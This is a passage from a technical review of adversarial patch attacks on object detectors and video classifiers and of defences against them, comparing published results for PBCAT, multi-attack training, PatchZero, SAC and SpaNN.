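Choosing the pieces by gradient gives a cleaner comparison, because the number of pieces and their total area stay the same. That choice raised AP by 19 points under AdvPatch, at least 46 under AdvTexture and 9 under AdvCaT. The result fits the experiments on undefended models, where scattered attacks also gained most from reaching the sensitive places.

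Even this comparison assumes that the two detectors had the same settings otherwise, which Li and colleagues don't state. Another of their experiments suggests that chance or unreported differences matter a lot. They varied the share of pieces that the trainer keeps:

| Share of the square kept | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.3 | 43.7 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
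| 70% | 63.0 | 19.0 | 43.7 |
| 100% (whole squares) | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |

The last row comes from the earlier table. Under AdvPatch, AP rises by 26 points, falls by 15 and rises again by 10 as the share grows. There is no obvious reason for this pattern, and Li and colleagues give only one result per setting, so the 5-point advantage of chosen pieces over whole squares under AdvPatch could easily be due to chance. The advantage of chosen pieces over random ones is more credible because it is larger and appears under all three attacks.

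### Smaller pieces and larger patches

If more scattering made better training patches, cutting the square into finer pieces should help. Li and colleagues tried 16 pieces, 64 pieces and single pixels, always keeping the half with the largest gradients. They also enlarged the square while dividing it into 16 pieces:

| Pieces | Side of square, share of box diagonal | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
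|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 64 | 28% | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Single pixels | 28% | 67.4 | 20.4 | 59.4 |
| 16 | 42% | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 16 | 57% | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

Training on 64 pieces instead of 16 made no real difference under AdvPatch but raised AP by about 10 points under each clothing attack. Of the three settings, single pixels gave the best result under AdvCaT and by far the worst under AdvTexture. Separate pixels may be too unlike the solid areas of a printed pattern to be useful in training, though this wouldn't explain the AdvCaT result.

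Larger squares did not solve the problem of large clothing patterns either. Doubling the side quadruples the area, so the chosen pieces then cover about a third of a square object's box. Li and colleagues suspect that such patches destroy too much information about the object and exceed what the network can learn. Training on several full-sized patches per object could cause the same problem, since the total area would also grow.

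### Faint noise as a substitute for background patches

Li and colleagues also use the noise to ensure that every part of the training image contains some adversarial change, since a printed patch could appear anywhere. But they don't test a patch placed only in the background, or several separate patches on one person, so PBCAT's robustness to both is unknown.

Their results for other detectors make it risky to assume that faint noise can stand in for a patch. These are the AP scores under AdvPatch:

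| Detector | Ordinary | Noise only | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| FCOS | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |

FCOS predicts boxes in a single stage, and DN-DETR is based on a transformer. Noise-only training helped two of the detectors but made FCOS much worse, and even full PBCAT left FCOS only 4 points above the ordinary version. Apart from patches on neighbouring objects, the background of PBCAT's training images contains only this noise. Attacking the PBCAT detectors with new corner patches, like those of Saha and colleagues, would show whether this is enough to protect against patches away from the object.

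### Rectangles and scattered pixels in video

An experiment on video classifiers gives the most direct evidence that training on one solid patch can fail against scattered changes. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, trained a separate copy of a network on each of four kinds of attack and tested every copy on all four. The network classified short clips, with frames of 112×112 pixels, into 101 human actions.

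The first attack was faint noise of up to 4 brightness steps on every pixel. The second put one 30×30 square, about 7 per cent of the area, at a random place in each frame. The third filled a border 10 pixels wide, which makes up a third of the frame. The fourth changed 100 randomly chosen pixels per frame, or 0.8 per cent. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Training | No attack | Noise | Square | Border | 100 pixels |
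|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Noise | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 |
| Square | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 |
| Border | 84.6 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| 100 pixels | 83.5 | 36.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 69.5 |

The network trained on squares was right on 69.0 per cent of clips with a square but only 17.6 per cent of clips with scattered pixels. The scattered pixels covered a ninth as much area as the square, so the failure can't be due to the attack changing more pixels. Training on scattered pixels didn't help against squares either.

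Noise training, however, worked almost as well against scattered pixels as training on the pixels themselves. For this network, 100 isolated pixels seem to have more in common with noise than with a patch. Four stickers would be solid blocks, so they might behave more like the square than like scattered pixels, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

The border results are more encouraging for off-object patches. The network trained on squares kept 54.0 per cent accuracy against a border with 4.5 times the area of its training patch. The border usually contains less of the action than the centre, although the training squares sometimes landed there too. The network trained on borders, whose patch never moved, had almost no robustness to squares elsewhere. Rao and colleagues' classifier trained on fixed-position patches failed in much the same way on traffic signs.

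The comparison with still images is limited because the square changes position in every frame, so a 40-frame clip contains up to 40 differently placed squares, and the network combines information across frames. The attacks also ran for only five optimisation steps in both training and testing, so stronger attacks would probably lower all these accuracies.

### Training on several attack types at once

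The natural response is to train on every type of attack the model might face. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) compared two ways of doing this. For each training image, the "average" strategy makes one attack of every type and trains on them all. The "max" strategy also makes them all, but trains only on the one with the highest loss. With both strategies, the computation needed to make the attacks grows in proportion to the number of types.

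Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one type of attack can rule out robustness to another. A simplified version of their example has two labels, +1 and −1, one strong feature that nearly always equals the label, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature averages 0.02 times the label and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features averages 200 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98 per cent of the time.

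A classifier could rely on the strong feature or on the sum of the weak ones. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.04, which is tiny compared with its natural variation, the average sum for a positive example falls from 200 to −200, but a shift that small can't flip the strong feature. If the attacker instead changes only the strong feature, by 2, it flips and the sum stays the same. Each classifier therefore resists one attack and fails against the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for this kind of data, no classifier's error averaged over the two attacks can be below 50 per cent, which is the error of always giving the same label.

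This conflict is between faint changes everywhere and a large change in one place. It could affect PBCAT, which trains on both, but it doesn't imply a conflict between single and scattered patches, since both make large changes to a few pixels. A model can resist both kinds of patch. In the 16-pixel strip, four sensitive pixels can each lower the score by 3. If all 16 pixels could instead lower it by 0.75 each, any four would lower it from 10 to 7, whether together or apart.

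On real images, combining attack types reduced accuracy moderately. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on faint noise and on an attack that limits the total change to the image, which favours large changes to relatively few pixels. The classifier trained only on noise had 71.0 per cent accuracy against noise, and the one trained only on the concentrated attack had 66.2 per cent against that attack. A single classifier with the same robustness to each could classify at most 66.2 per cent of images correctly under both attacks. The max strategy reached 61.1 per cent on this measure and the average strategy 59.4. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) warns that these scores might fall if the attacker restarted from several random points, but Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10.

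They also let the attacker mix types within one image. A classifier trained with the max strategy on noise and on small rotations and shifts had 65.7 per cent accuracy when the attacker had to choose one type, but 56.0 per cent when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. A patch attacker could similarly put part of the patch area on the object and the rest in the background. Training on some images with on-object patches and others with background patches may not protect against that.

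### A separate branch for each type

Lo and Patel found much larger costs when they applied the two strategies to video. They trained on clean clips, noise and squares, and kept the border and scattered-pixel attacks for testing. The last column of the table gives the share of clips that the network classified correctly both without an attack and under each of the four:

| Training | No attack | Noise | Square | Border | 100 pixels | All five |
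|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average strategy | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 17.3 |
| Max strategy | 72.8 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 49.4 | 5.5 |
| Separate branches | 83.7 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 40.7 |

The last row is Lo and Patel's own method. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its typical average and spread. Lo and Patel argue that these statistics differ so much between clean, noisy and patched clips that one shared set suits none of them. Their network therefore has a separate set of normalisation values for each of the three kinds of training clip, but shares all its other weights. A separate classifier guesses the kind of clip and selects the matching set.

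The branches worked well, but training on squares still did little to prepare the network for scattered pixels. When Lo and Patel sent clips with scattered pixels through the square branch, accuracy was 26.6 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent through the noise branch. Each of their test clips contained only one type of attack, so they did not test clips with both a patch and scattered pixels, which would suit neither branch.

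The scores in the table apply only if every clip reaches the right branch. The all-five score was 42.5 per cent with the automatic selector and an attacker who optimised against the branch for each attack type. When the attacker optimised against the whole system, the score rose to 63.0 per cent. Lo and Patel count this as extra robustness, but the squares in that test stayed almost as grey as they had started, so the optimisation had largely failed. An attacker would use the more effective method, so 42.5 per cent is the better estimate.

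Tramèr and Boneh had seen a similar problem with handwritten digits. Their networks trained on three attack types appeared robust to gradient-based attacks, but accuracy fell to about 50 per cent once they included gradient-free attacks. Training had made the gradients uninformative without removing the weakness. Tests of scattered patches also need to include gradient-free attacks.

Branches also lost their advantage against scattered pixels on still images. In a later test on CIFAR-10, Lo and Patel's method had 60.9 per cent accuracy against scattered pixels, while the average strategy had 67.8 per cent and the max strategy 73.6 per cent. Lo and Patel's method still had the best score across all the attacks, at 36.9 per cent.

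### Finding and removing the patches instead

A defender could also leave the model unchanged and train a second network to find patches and cover them. In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel as normal or adversarial. The defence then paints the pixels labelled adversarial in the dataset's average colour and passes the image to the original model.

An attacker who knows about the patch finder can try to fool it too, so Xu and colleagues trained it in two stages. They first used patches that attacked only the original model, then patches optimised against both networks and remade at every training step. They began with the easier patches because an untrained finder gives the attacker misleading gradients.

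PatchZero did better than patch training in tests. On aerial photographs with one patch covering 9 per cent of the image, a patch-trained classifier had 71.8 per cent accuracy. PatchZero had 81.2 per cent, even when the attacker targeted both of its networks. The gap was larger for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, where average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 was 31.9 per cent with patch training and 60.0 per cent with PatchZero.

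When Li and colleagues tested PatchZero against AdvPatch, it raised the detector's AP only from 37.3 to 38.5 per cent. They had to rebuild the method from its description, so their version may have been weaker than the original.

PatchZero labels individual pixels, so its procedure doesn't limit the number of patches. Xu and colleagues report tests that varied the patch's size, position and shape, but none that varied the number. After training only on squares, PatchZero kept an mAP of 20.7 per cent against diamonds, octagons and rectangles, compared with 27.3 per cent without an attack and zero for the undefended detector.

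SAC, the defence introduced in *Segment and Complete*, depends more directly on there being a single patch. It also labels pixels, then tries to repair gaps in the result. If the trained network has marked most of a square, SAC covers the whole square. More precisely, it covers every possible s×s square for which:

`(number of pixels where the square and the marked area differ) / s² ≤ γ`

The threshold γ has to be below 1, because at 1 even an image with no marked pixels would pass. If two s×s patches are far apart and the network marks both perfectly, a candidate square that matches one patch exactly still differs from the marked area by all s² pixels of the other, so the ratio is 1. No other position or size does better, so the repair step covers nothing. Liu and colleagues describe a version for unknown shapes that keeps the originally marked pixels as well. It could still remove both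 patches, but without the guarantee that the repair step provides for a single square.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues did test on more patches than they trained on. They trained SpaNN only on images with single patches. It measures how the strongly active points in the network's first layer cluster as the threshold for "strongly active" rises, and a small classifier uses these measurements to decide whether the image contains a patch. The table shows how often SpaNN and three other tools correctly told attacked ImageNet images from clean ones, counting only attacks that had fooled the classifier:

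| Tool | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |

Themis raises an alarm if hiding one suspicious region changes the model's answer. With several patches, hiding one may not change the answer because the others still fool the model. NAPGuard looks for the patches themselves, so every extra patch gives it another chance to find one.

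The total patch area grew with the number of patches here, which may have made the attacks easier to spot. On photographs of people, where the total area was kept equal, SpaNN's accuracy rose from 90.2 per cent with one patch per person to 95.1 per cent with two. Themis also improved, from 87.9 to 92.6 per cent, so it doesn't fail on every task as it did on ImageNet.

SpaNN's results suggest that the ability to recognise patches can transfer from one patch to several more easily than the ability to resist them. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, but optimised it only for single patches. As the attack got better at evading SpaNN, it got worse at fooling the detector.
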